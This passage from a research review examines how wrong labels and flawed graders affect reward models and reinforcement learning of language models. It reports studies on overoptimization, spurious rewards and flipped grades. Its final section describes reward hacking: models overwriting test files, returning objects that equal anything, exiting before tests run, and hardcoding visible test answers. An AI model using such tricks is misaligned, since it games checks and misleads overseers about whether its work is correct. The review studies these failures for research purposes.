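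Errors with large margins are the most dangerous because they give a policy a strong incentive to produce bad responses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a Bradley–Terry reward model with one trained on graded ratings such as "slightly better". On a standard test, the Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average margin of 3.83, and the other model ranked 282 wrongly, by an average margin of 0.50. The eightfold difference in margin may overstate the contrast, because margins from two reward models are comparable only if their scores have similar scales.

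Accuracy also doesn't fully predict how useful a reward model will be. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same data, a standard one and one that writes out a judgement before scoring. The standard model was more accurate on a common benchmark, at 86.3% against 84.3%. But it did worse in *best-of-n sampling*, where a model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. When each reward model picked from eight responses by a small model, the standard model's picks won 14.7% of comparisons against a reference model, and the judgement-writing model's picks won 20.0%.

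Wu also tested the flipped reward models with best-of-n sampling. The models picked from up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model trained on clean labels scored the picks. With 50% of labels flipped, picking the highest-scoring response was no better than picking at random. The flipped model's own scores still rose with n, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress.

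### A third of 300,000 labels wrong

In the largest controlled test of label errors, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, as the source of true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, starting from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

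Their theory treats optimization as picking the best response from many whose true rewards follow a normal distribution. Let M be the number of comparisons, v the standard deviation of true reward, and a the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K is the allowed KL divergence from the original policy. The average gain in true reward then satisfies

gain ≤ v × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2aM)))

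The best of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation v lies roughly v√(2 log n) above the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about the quality of any others, so the number of comparisons limits the gain in the same way that n does. If K is large enough, the gain should grow in proportion to √(log M). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. Random label errors do not change the upper limit on the gain, and the number of parameters does not appear in it.

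To test this, the team sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. In the clean version, the label always favored the response with the higher gold score. In the noisy version, the label was a random draw from the Bradley–Terry probability, and 33.6% of labels differed from the clean ones. The team drew the noisy labels once, kept them fixed, and trained each reward model for one pass. They then used the reward models to pick from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

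The predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in gains for the 0.6-billion model with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. For the 1.7-billion model, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. A curve proportional to √M fitted much worse, explaining less than 80% in the noisy runs. A curve proportional to log M fitted the noisy runs about as well as the predicted one, so the experiment supports slow growth but doesn't determine its exact form.

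These figures describe the shape of the curves, not their height, so a large and a small reward model could both follow √(log M) closely even if label errors harmed one far more than the other. Also, the 4-billion-parameter model was trained only on clean labels, so the comparison under noise covers just two sizes.

The 33.6% figure also differs from flipping a third of the labels at random. The noisy labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the gold model's scores, so a reward model that fitted them perfectly would recover the true margins without shrinkage. Most of the wrong labels fall on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does little harm, and even those pairs get the right label at least half the time. This may explain why the signal remained here but not when Wu reversed every close pair.

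Aouad and colleagues also report the gain at the number of responses that gave the highest gold score. A developer has no gold model and might use more responses than that. The experiments did not train a policy, although one version reweighted the sampled responses to approximate the result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

### Optimizing too far

The standard measurements of the second step are older and used labels without errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and then optimized policies against them. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell while the smaller reward model's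 score kept rising, a pattern called *overoptimization*.

The two methods of optimization gave slightly different curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, then

best-of-n sampling: change in true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: change in true reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial improvement in true reward, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. With best-of-n sampling, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). If β halves and α stays the same, the policy can move twice as far before true reward starts to fall, and the maximum gain doubles.

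Gao and colleagues first varied the size of the reward model while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters. Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, so their peaks were higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

They then kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion. True reward peaked at almost the same distance for both policies, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly identical, so the larger one did not exploit the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimization, mainly because it started out better. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

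This is some of the most direct evidence that a larger policy does not exploit a flawed reward more, but it covers only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that stronger ones might not follow the same pattern. The flaws in the reward came from the reward model's limited size and data. If raters' mistakes instead gave the reward model a consistent bias, a larger policy might exploit that bias more easily.

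### Ensembles under noisy labels

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and added label errors. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their policy 1.4 billion. They trained reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters for five passes over the data, either with clean labels or with 25% of the labels wrong. Five passes allow more memorization than the single pass in Wu's experiments and those of Aouad and colleagues.

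With clean labels, the team had difficulty producing overoptimization by best-of-n sampling, even with 12,500 responses per prompt, but it appeared when 25% of the labels were wrong. Even with those errors, larger reward models led to better results by the gold score, in line with the earlier findings. This is the best evidence that a larger reward model helps when the error share is fixed, though the largest one was small by current standards.

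The team's main interest was in *ensembles*, groups of reward models that score each response together. They trained five copies of each reward model on the same data, with different random starting weights for the scoring layer and a different order of examples. They then combined the scores in one of three ways:

- the average of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores

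The last two are cautious because a response cannot score well by fooling only one reward model. With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods avoided overoptimization with both kinds of labels, but averaging still overoptimized when labels were noisy. Ensembles also helped when 35% of labels were wrong, though the team tested that level only with 44-million-parameter reward models.

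In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. In one example, the policy trained against a single reward model answered a question about the nearest airport to Seattle by repeatedly stating that the airport was a major hub. Coste and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to favour long answers regardless of content, the same tendency that Wu measured.

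With 25% wrong labels and best-of-n sampling, the responses picked by the variance-penalty ensemble beat those picked by single reward models 61% of the time at 7 million parameters, 58% at 44 million and 74% at 1.3 billion. Simple averaging did almost as well at the largest size, with 72%. Averaging removes errors that differ between the five copies, so the largest reward models may have had more of these errors. That would be consistent with large reward models picking up more noise from wrong labels, but the team gives these win rates at the smallest and largest sizes only for noisy labels, so the difference between sizes could have other causes. That difference was also much smaller in reinforcement learning, where the win rates were 59%, 63% and 63%.

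Averaging would not remove errors that all five reward models learned from the same flipped labels. If raters consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, all five models could learn that preference, and their agreement would make it look reliable.

### Reward-model size, policy size and the gaps between them

The experiments cover different parts of the problem:

| Study | Wrong labels | Reward-model parameters | Optimization |
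|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | None | 3 million to 3 billion | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning, two policy sizes |
| Coste and colleagues | 0% and 25%; 35% at one size | 7 million to 1.3 billion | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning, one policy size |
| Shen and colleagues | Up to at least 40% | 350 million to 7 billion | None |
| Wu | 0% to 50% | 86 million and 2 billion | Best-of-n, one policy size |
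| Aouad and colleagues | 0% and 33.6% | 0.6 to 4 billion; noisy labels up to 1.7 billion | Best-of-n and reweighting, one policy size |

The evidence that scale helps is strongest for the reward model. With clean labels, a larger reward model let the policy improve further before true reward fell, and this advantage remained when 25% of labels were randomly wrong. The large accuracy losses of the base 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model are the main evidence against this, but the chat version did not have such losses on HH-RLHF. The larger reward model may have done better for reasons unrelated to label errors, so these results do not measure whether larger models absorb more errors.

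Larger reward models may do worse than smaller ones when the wrong labels follow a pattern. In the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, larger reward models probably lost more accuracy to a weak supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. No experiment in the table compares reward models of several sizes from one family on a patterned error, such as a consistent preference for confident answers.

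The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of policy size. Gao and colleagues varied policy size with clean labels, but no experiment in the table varied it with wrong ones. Their finding that two policies of different sizes exploited a reward model equally may not hold once label errors have weakened the reward model's preference for good answers but not its preference for long ones. A larger policy might exploit the preference for length less because its ordinary answers are already good, or it might learn more quickly that longer answers get higher reward.

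## Reinforcement learning with a set share of wrong grades

RLVR trains the policy directly on the grader's grades, without a reward model, so an experimenter can set the share of wrong grades and see what the policy learns from them. Several teams have done this since 2025, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Two papers from 2025 reported that language models improve almost as much with badly corrupted rewards as with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replied that the evidence was contaminated and that wrong reference answers do serious harm. The teams used different types of error, which explains much of the disagreement.

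### Large gains from wrong and random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and several deliberately bad rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which it solved 49.4% before training. These are the gains after 300 training steps:

| Reward | Responses that earn it | Gain in points |
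|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those with the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | The same, using only problems where that answer was marked wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The model gained almost as much from incorrect labels, where the error share was supposedly 100%, as from correct ones. Shao and colleagues traced much of this gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did so in 65% of them, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Under most of the rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. Llama and OLMo models did not use code effectively in this way, and the bad rewards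 mostly left their accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

The gain from random rewards is harder to explain, because these rewards don't depend on the response, so every response has an expected advantage of zero. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping, which can strengthen already common behaviours even when the reward contains no information. When they removed clipping, the typical gain disappeared, although scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly says that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

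Other researchers doubt that the gains reflect better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination, meaning that the models' pretraining data included the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that bad rewards switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. Some of Shao and colleagues' results fit this view. Incorrect and random rewards each raised scores by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 AIME, held after the models' training data ended, only the correct reward raised scores by more than 4.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that a trained model should at least beat its untrained version prompted with a few worked examples.

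Accuracy can rise sharply under a wrong reward if training happens to strengthen a useful behavior, so a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a model was unaffected by the errors.

### Forty per cent of grades flipped

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a critic. The grades were otherwise correct, but for a set share of problems they flipped the grades of all four of the model's responses. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85% with clean grades and 72.02% with grades flipped on 40% of problems, but training collapsed when the share was 50%.

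The rise from 5% to 72% probably overstates how well the model tolerates wrong grades. Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model before training, using a different prompt, so much of the improvement may come from learning to present answers in the form the grader expected. If so, the model's mathematics improved by perhaps 34 points, and the loss of 3.8 points is large enough by comparison to matter.

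Lv and colleagues also report training for only 150 steps with a batch size of 128, which covers at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems. If training went through the problems in order, the model saw each one at most once and could not have memorized a wrong grade through repetition, so the result is weak evidence about persistent errors.

In another experiment, they rewarded 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first I need to", regardless of the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21% and then fell, because the model kept re-examining its work until it ran out of space, sometimes after it had already found the right answer. This is a clear example of absorption, since only the flawed reward favoured this repeated checking. A penalty for repeated text did not prevent the checking, because the model varied its wording.

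Tolerance was lower on open-ended questions, where Lv and colleagues used reward models of different accuracy. The policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model had a win rate only 4 percentage points above its loss rate against a policy trained with a 75% accurate model, but 25 points above against one trained with a 65% accurate model. The least accurate reward model also gave less varied scores, so its mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

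### Wrong answers that were right

Zhu and Kang checked by hand 20 of the labels that Shao and colleagues had treated as incorrect, and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognize the right answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and GPT-5 to compare the labels with those lists. They removed 16.4% of the labels, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. Finally, they checked 100 examples by hand and found no mistakes in GPT-5's judgements.

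They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems for three passes. Compared with training on correct answers, accuracy was lower by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on AMC, an easier competition than AIME. The two AIME sets have 60 problems in total, so 10 points is six problems.

The model did no better than one trained with the format reward. It therefore seems to have learned nothing useful from wrong answers beyond how to present an answer. This weakens the claim that a model can learn mathematics from wrong labels, but does little to weaken Shao and colleagues' explanation, because they also attributed the gains to abilities the model already had.

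Zhu and Kang also mixed correct and wrong answers in different proportions. The average loss grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%, and they found no safe level of error. The 1.5-point loss is more relevant to a developer who suspects that a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, and "destructive" is a strong word for a loss of that size.

During training, the model earned 149% more reward on average with wrong reference answers than with correct ones, because the wrong references were its own most common answers on problems it tended to get wrong. Suppose it answers one of these problems with 17 in 40% of attempts and with the correct 12 in 16%. The average reward is then 0.40 if the reference is 17 and 0.16 if it is 12, so the wrong reference yields 150% more. In the terms of Yang and colleagues, these wrong references were active, because the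 policy could readily produce them.

Zhu and Kang call the result a confirmation-bias loop, in which training strengthens mistakes the model already tends to make and makes it less likely to try alternatives. After training, the model's outputs were less varied, and its average response on AIME problems fell from 1,343 tokens to 932. It also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts at each one. These signs are consistent with absorption but do not measure it. A direct measure would compare how often the model and a copy trained on correct answers give the untrained model's most common wrong answer to a new problem.

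Replacing the reference answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 did even more damage. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though most of these references should have been inactive. When nearly every response fails, the few that match by luck receive very large advantages, and some of them will be careless guesses. That may be why random answers did more harm than random rewards, which favour good and bad responses equally.

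### Errors drawn afresh at every grading

Plesner and colleagues tested the opposite kind of error. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each, and drew new errors every time a problem came up. The training set had only 374 problems, so the model saw each one about 33 times in 260 steps. Many correct grades would usually follow a wrong one on the same problem.

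In the main experiment they sometimes flipped every test result for all 16 programs in a group. They measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, with a deduction for responses that contained no code block, and averaged two late checkpoints. The score was 0.890 with clean grades. The losses, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Groups flipped | Change in points | Interval |
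|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The estimated loss stays within 1 point up to 20% errors, but the intervals include losses of almost 3 points. The intervals also reflect only the variation between training runs, and a different set of 90 problems could give different results. At 40% errors, the model was less likely than the clean-trained model to solve a problem on the first attempt, but just as likely to solve it at least once in 16 attempts. In Zhu and Kang's results, by contrast, wrong references reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. Redrawn errors may make a model less reliable without removing its correct solutions, though this part of the comparison rests on two runs per setting.

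The team compared whole-group flips, in theory the mildest pattern, with three others at the same 10% rate. These are the scores at the last checkpoint:

| Results that flip together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean grades) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests, for all programs | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for all programs | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
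| One test, for one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors that affected programs separately did more harm than errors shared by the whole group. Lv and colleagues had expected the reverse, and flipped the grades for whole problems because they thought flipping those for single responses would only slow training. The mathematics supports Plesner and colleagues' result, since separate flips change which programs in a group score best, but most of the settings in the table had only one or two runs.

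The team also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy scored 0.869 at the last checkpoint. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked early and fell to 0.652 by the last checkpoint, while the scores the grader gave kept rising. Both graders accepted more than 90% of correct test results, but the smaller one wrongly accepted more failures. Unlike the planted errors, a language model's mistakes tend to recur on similar code, so a policy could learn to produce wrong programs that the grader accepts. The decline is consistent with this, but the team ran each grader only once and did not identify any particular trick.

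### Testing the sign of J

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction that the sign of J determines whether a policy improves. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes over 10,239 Python problems, drew new grading errors for every response and repeated each setting five times. The untrained model solved 12.8% of new problems. Accuracy rose to 20.8% with clean grades and to 18.6% when J was 0.7. It barely changed when J was 0 (13.4%) and fell to 0.16% when J was −0.1.

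They also compared two graders that each had a J of 0.3. Accuracy reached 16.0% with the one that rejected 70% of correct programs and 14.6% with the one that accepted 70% of wrong programs. Their theory predicts this order for a weak policy.

Other experiments show where the theory stops predicting results well. When J is 0, it predicts aimless drift, and the results vary widely. Lv and colleagues' model collapsed, Plesner and colleagues' four runs with half the groups flipped ended far apart, and Shao and colleagues' mathematics model gained 21.4 points from random rewards.

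The contrast is sharper when J is negative. This happens when every reference answer is wrong, because correct responses earn nothing and some wrong ones earn reward. Shao and colleagues' model still became more accurate in this case. Rad and colleagues' equation treats all wrong responses alike, but with a wrong reference, only responses that end in one particular, often plausible answer earn reward. Producing that answer may require a complete solution in the right format, and training strengthens those useful parts along with the mistake. In Rad and colleagues' experiment with negative J, any broken program could earn the reward, so there was no such benefit.

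### Why equal error shares do unequal harm

The losses are closer than the papers' titles suggest, once they are set beside the type and share of error:

| Experiment | Type of error | Share wrong | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, Python | Redrawn, whole group | 10% | 0.6 |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Fixed wrong references | 10% | 1.5 |
| Rad and colleagues, Python | Redrawn, each response | 10% of correct and 20% of wrong responses | 2.2 |
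| Lv and colleagues, mathematics | Whole problem, seen at most once | 40% | 3.8 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Python | Redrawn, whole group | 40% | 8.4 |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Fixed wrong references | 100% | 9.8 |

With 10% of grades wrong, Zhu and Kang's loss falls inside Plesner and colleagues' confidence interval, so the two results do not contradict each other. But the tasks and scores differ, so a point in one row is not equivalent to a point in another. For example, Rad and colleagues' 2.2 points are more than a quarter of the 8.0 points that clean training gained.

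The same share of errors can also leave very different amounts of correct signal. If a share ε of grades is flipped, J is 1 − 2ε, which reaches zero at 50%. If a share ε of reference answers is wrong, correct responses fail on those problems, but only the wrong responses that match the reference pass. If a fraction m of wrong responses match, then

J = 1 − ε(1 + m)

With ε at 50% and m at 0.3, J is still 0.35, so judged by J alone, a wrong reference does less harm than a flipped grade. This helps explain why flipping half the grades ruined training in two of the experiments, while Zhu and Kang's model still learned with half the references wrong.

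A wrong reference has the disadvantage of recurring in every pass through the data. Zhu and Kang object to Lv and colleagues' design because real checking programs are usually deterministic and return the same wrong verdict each time. Zhu and Kang's training curves suggest that this repetition matters. Accuracy with entirely wrong references peaked at around step 200, which is about one pass through the 12,769 problems at 64 per step, and then declined. Accuracy with correct references kept rising until about step 600. The policy may have picked up general habits in the first pass and specific mistakes in the later ones, much as the theory of persistent errors predicts, but the timing could also be a coincidence. A run that used a new wrong answer for each problem in every pass would help settle this, because it would remove the repetition while keeping the share of errors the same.

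### Small comparisons of model size

Most of these experiments used one model size, and the others were not designed to measure the effect of size. Plesner and colleagues came closest to a fair test by comparing Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B on the same data with redrawn whole-group errors. At 5% errors, each model's best score was close to its best score without added errors. At 40%, the original results were 0.804 for the smaller model and 0.769 for the larger one, which suggested that the errors harmed the larger model more.

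The team then trained more copies of the 8-billion-parameter model with different random seeds, which change the order of the problems and the responses the model samples. With 40% of grades wrong, the model's average best score rose to 0.817, slightly ahead of the smaller model's. The team did not add runs for the smaller model, and they conclude that the results do not show either size to be more robust.

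This could easily happen, because the 8-billion-parameter model's best scores at 40% errors had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across runs, the same as the original gap between the two sizes. If the smaller model varies as much, an experimenter would need about 20 runs of each size, plus as many clean runs, to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point difference in tolerance. Each run took about 64 GPU-hours.

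Lv and colleagues also compared sizes within one family and found that Qwen2.5-3B tolerated flipped grades about as well as Qwen2.5-7B. Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the three, tolerated them poorly and was also weaker with clean grades. Ability in mathematics before training therefore seems to matter more than parameter count. The smaller Qwen model did worse on open-ended questions, and its training collapsed with ordinary reward models. That could reflect lower tolerance, but the model might have done poorly even with perfect rewards.

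Shao and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took more than 100 steps to benefit from random rewards, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved within 50. They report that smaller models are generally less likely to benefit from such rewards, and suggest that larger models have more knowledge from pretraining that the rewards can bring out.

Missing knowledge does not fully explain the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results, though. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with a sentence about using Python, its accuracy rose by 24.2 points, compared with 15.0 for the larger model. The smaller model already had the useful habit, but random rewards strengthened it more slowly. In either case, the comparison measures how much models gain from a meaningless reward, not how much wrong behaviour they learn.

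### Five large models and one faulty dataset

Zhu and Kang's second experiment used the largest models in this literature and real human mistakes. The task was to translate questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. They took 600 random examples from the training set of BIRD, a widely used dataset, and corrected each one by hand, and a second person checked each correction. They found errors in 372 of the 600 examples (62%). They then trained five models on the original examples and on the corrected ones, for ten passes each, and tested them on questions whose answers other people had already corrected.

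The models were Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 685 billion parameters. Training on the faulty examples lowered every model's accuracy, by between 5.7 and 12.1 points, so errors in training data can hurt even models with several hundred billion parameters. Zhu and Kang do not analyse whether the loss grows or shrinks with model size.

A trend across these five models would be hard to interpret anyway. They come from four developers and differ in pretraining data and in the amount of earlier reinforcement learning, and a model with more SQL training might be less affected by the wrong grades at any size. Their order by size also depends on which parameters are counted. Three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token: about 5 billion in GPT-OSS-120B, 22 billion in Qwen3-235B and 37 billion in DeepSeek-V3.1.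 The other two use all of theirs. By parameters used per token, Llama is the largest of the five and GPT-OSS the smallest.

Chance could also produce much of the spread. The test has about 500 questions. If the two versions of a model differ in correctness on a fifth of them, the measured loss has a standard error of about 2 points. Five models with the same true loss could easily show measured losses spanning 4 or 5 points, and the observed range is 6.4 points.

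Adding more sizes from one model family would remove some of these problems, but another would remain, because Zhu and Kang's wrong mathematics answers were the most common mistakes of one 7-billion-parameter model. A larger model would probably make those mistakes less often, so fewer of the wrong labels would reward an answer it gave. If each model instead trained on its own most common mistakes, every size would face errors it could easily produce, but the labels and problems would differ between sizes. Using the same labels for every model measures how different sizes respond to the same faulty dataset, which a developer choosing a model size needs to know. Using each model's own mistakes comes closer to measuring how readily each size learns a wrong answer once it has produced one.

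## Experiments with graders that can be exploited

In several experiments with exploitable errors, such as the overwritable test file, hacking differed greatly between model sizes, but larger models hacked more in some and less in others.

### Small networks and badly designed rewards

Pan and colleagues found early evidence that larger models exploit flawed rewards more. They trained small networks from scratch in four simulations, where the networks controlled self-driving cars, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a diabetic patient and played the Atari game Riverraid. The team wrote nine flawed rewards. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, and others measured the wrong quantity or covered only part of the simulation. The team also changed the width and depth of the networks, which varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

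In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge cars onto a highway with little disruption. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp, so highway traffic never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as the networks grew. Behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size in four of these, including the traffic example. The fifth was the insulin simulation, where the flawed reward measured health risk and the true reward was the patient's total cost. The larger network's treatment was safer but more expensive, so this case counts as a failure only if cost is the right measure.

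Increasing network size did no harm in the other four cases. In one version of Riverraid, the flawed reward favoured staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they also passed more checkpoints and scored more points in the game.

A fall in true reward is good evidence of absorption, because a larger network trained on the true reward should do at least as well as a smaller one. But these rewards were wrong by design rather than on a set share of items, so there was no error share to hold fixed. The networks were also trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model may already be able to tamper with a test.

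### A small share of cheating in the fine-tuning data

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task for language models in which both the flawed and the true reward are easy to compute. The model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each number once. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank space for the answer, and another with the test. The model returns both files and earns the reward if the test passes, so on every task it can cheat by editing the test or the puzzle.

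The team first trained eight models with GRPO alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not solve a puzzle. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, as a developer without a better check might do. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. The team used this data to fine-tune the six models that had not learned to cheat, making five passes over it, and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

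| Model | Weights trained | Hacking after RL alone | Hacking after fine-tuning and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | All | About 60% | Not in this comparison |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | All | None learned | Not sustained |
| Llama 3.2 3B | All | None learned | Under 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | All | None learned | Under 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adapter | None learned | Above 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Adapter | Learned to hack | Not in this comparison |
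| Qwen3-8B | Adapter | None learned | Above 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adapter | None learned | Near zero |

The last column doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of training method, because the team trained all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models but only an adapter in the larger ones. Either could explain why the larger models, apart from Llama 3.1 8B, seem more susceptible. The results without fine-tuning show no consistent trend with size. Among the general Qwen2.5 models the smaller one learned to hack, while among the Coder models the larger one did.

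When the team removed the hacks, which made up 1.2% of the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B, the model's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, although the loophole was still there. With the hacks included, the model seems to have learned a specific trick from them, almost always replacing the test with one that accepts anything. Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no examples, instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

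The cheating spread to other tasks in a different form. On HumanEval, the trained models sometimes wrote programs that only returned the answers to the visible tests. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed those tests, the share written this way rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning.

To test whether the share of hacks matters, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the three 3-billion-parameter models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama 3.2 3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time at every share, though it took longer to reach that rate with 5% hacks. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at hacking about 19% of the time and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20% hacks, both reached 45% to 52%.

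The team concludes that the share of hacks matters, not just their number, unlike in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. The 2,000-example test cannot establish this by itself, because raising the share from 5% to 20% also raised the number of hacks from 100 to 400. Comparing it with the first experiment is more informative. Llama 3.2 3B hacked less than 20% of the time after seeing about 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, but about 80% of the time after seeing 100 among 2,000. However, the smaller dataset also contained far fewer honest solutions, so the model may have been worse at solving the puzzles. All three models were the same size, so the test cannot show whether larger models need a smaller share.

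### How a rare trick takes over

Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its responses, and each training step uses eight responses to each of 32 prompts. On average, about 2.6 of the 256 responses will be cheats. Each one gets a large advantage if the other responses to its prompt fail. The update makes the trick more likely on other tasks with the same loophole, so the next step contains slightly more cheating. The cheating rate grows slowly at first and then faster.

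Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how common a trick has to be for this to happen. Their graders were language models that checked answers to mathematics problems and sometimes accepted meaningless responses, such as a single bracket. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced such responses by itself, so the team fine-tuned it to produce 14 kinds at low rates. They then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps and calculated the *exposure* of each trick:

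exposure = responses per step × share of responses that use the trick × share of those that the grader accepts

For example, if 2% of 256 responses use a trick and the grader accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is about 3.1 rewarded responses per step. At least one trick spread in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first to spread always had the highest exposure. In just six of those 12 runs, it was also the trick that the grader accepted most often. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 spread in the main runs. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time a trick took to spread.

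Problem difficulty also mattered. The team ran 12 matched pairs of experiments, each with one experiment on problems that the original policy solved 17% of the time and one on problems that it solved 76% of the time. A trick spread in seven of the experiments on harder problems and in none of those on easier problems. This is consistent with GRPO giving a cheat a smaller advantage on easy problems.

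Lyu and colleagues used only one policy, but their results suggest two ways that size could matter. A larger model may produce a given trick more or less often at the start, and it will usually solve more of the same problems. If it produces tricks more often but also solves more problems, the two effects work against each other.

### More hacking in larger coding models

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) found that hacking increased with model size. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on competitive programming problems, with a grader that had incomplete tests and three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before the tests ran, or add a file that interfered with the testing software. A response counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed grader's tests but less than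 10% of a complete set.

With the same training budget, the final hacking rate was 8% at 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. The rate rose by about 18 percentage points per doubling of size between the first two models and by 17 points between the last two, so the results fit a steady rise just as well as the threshold Beigi and colleagues describe.

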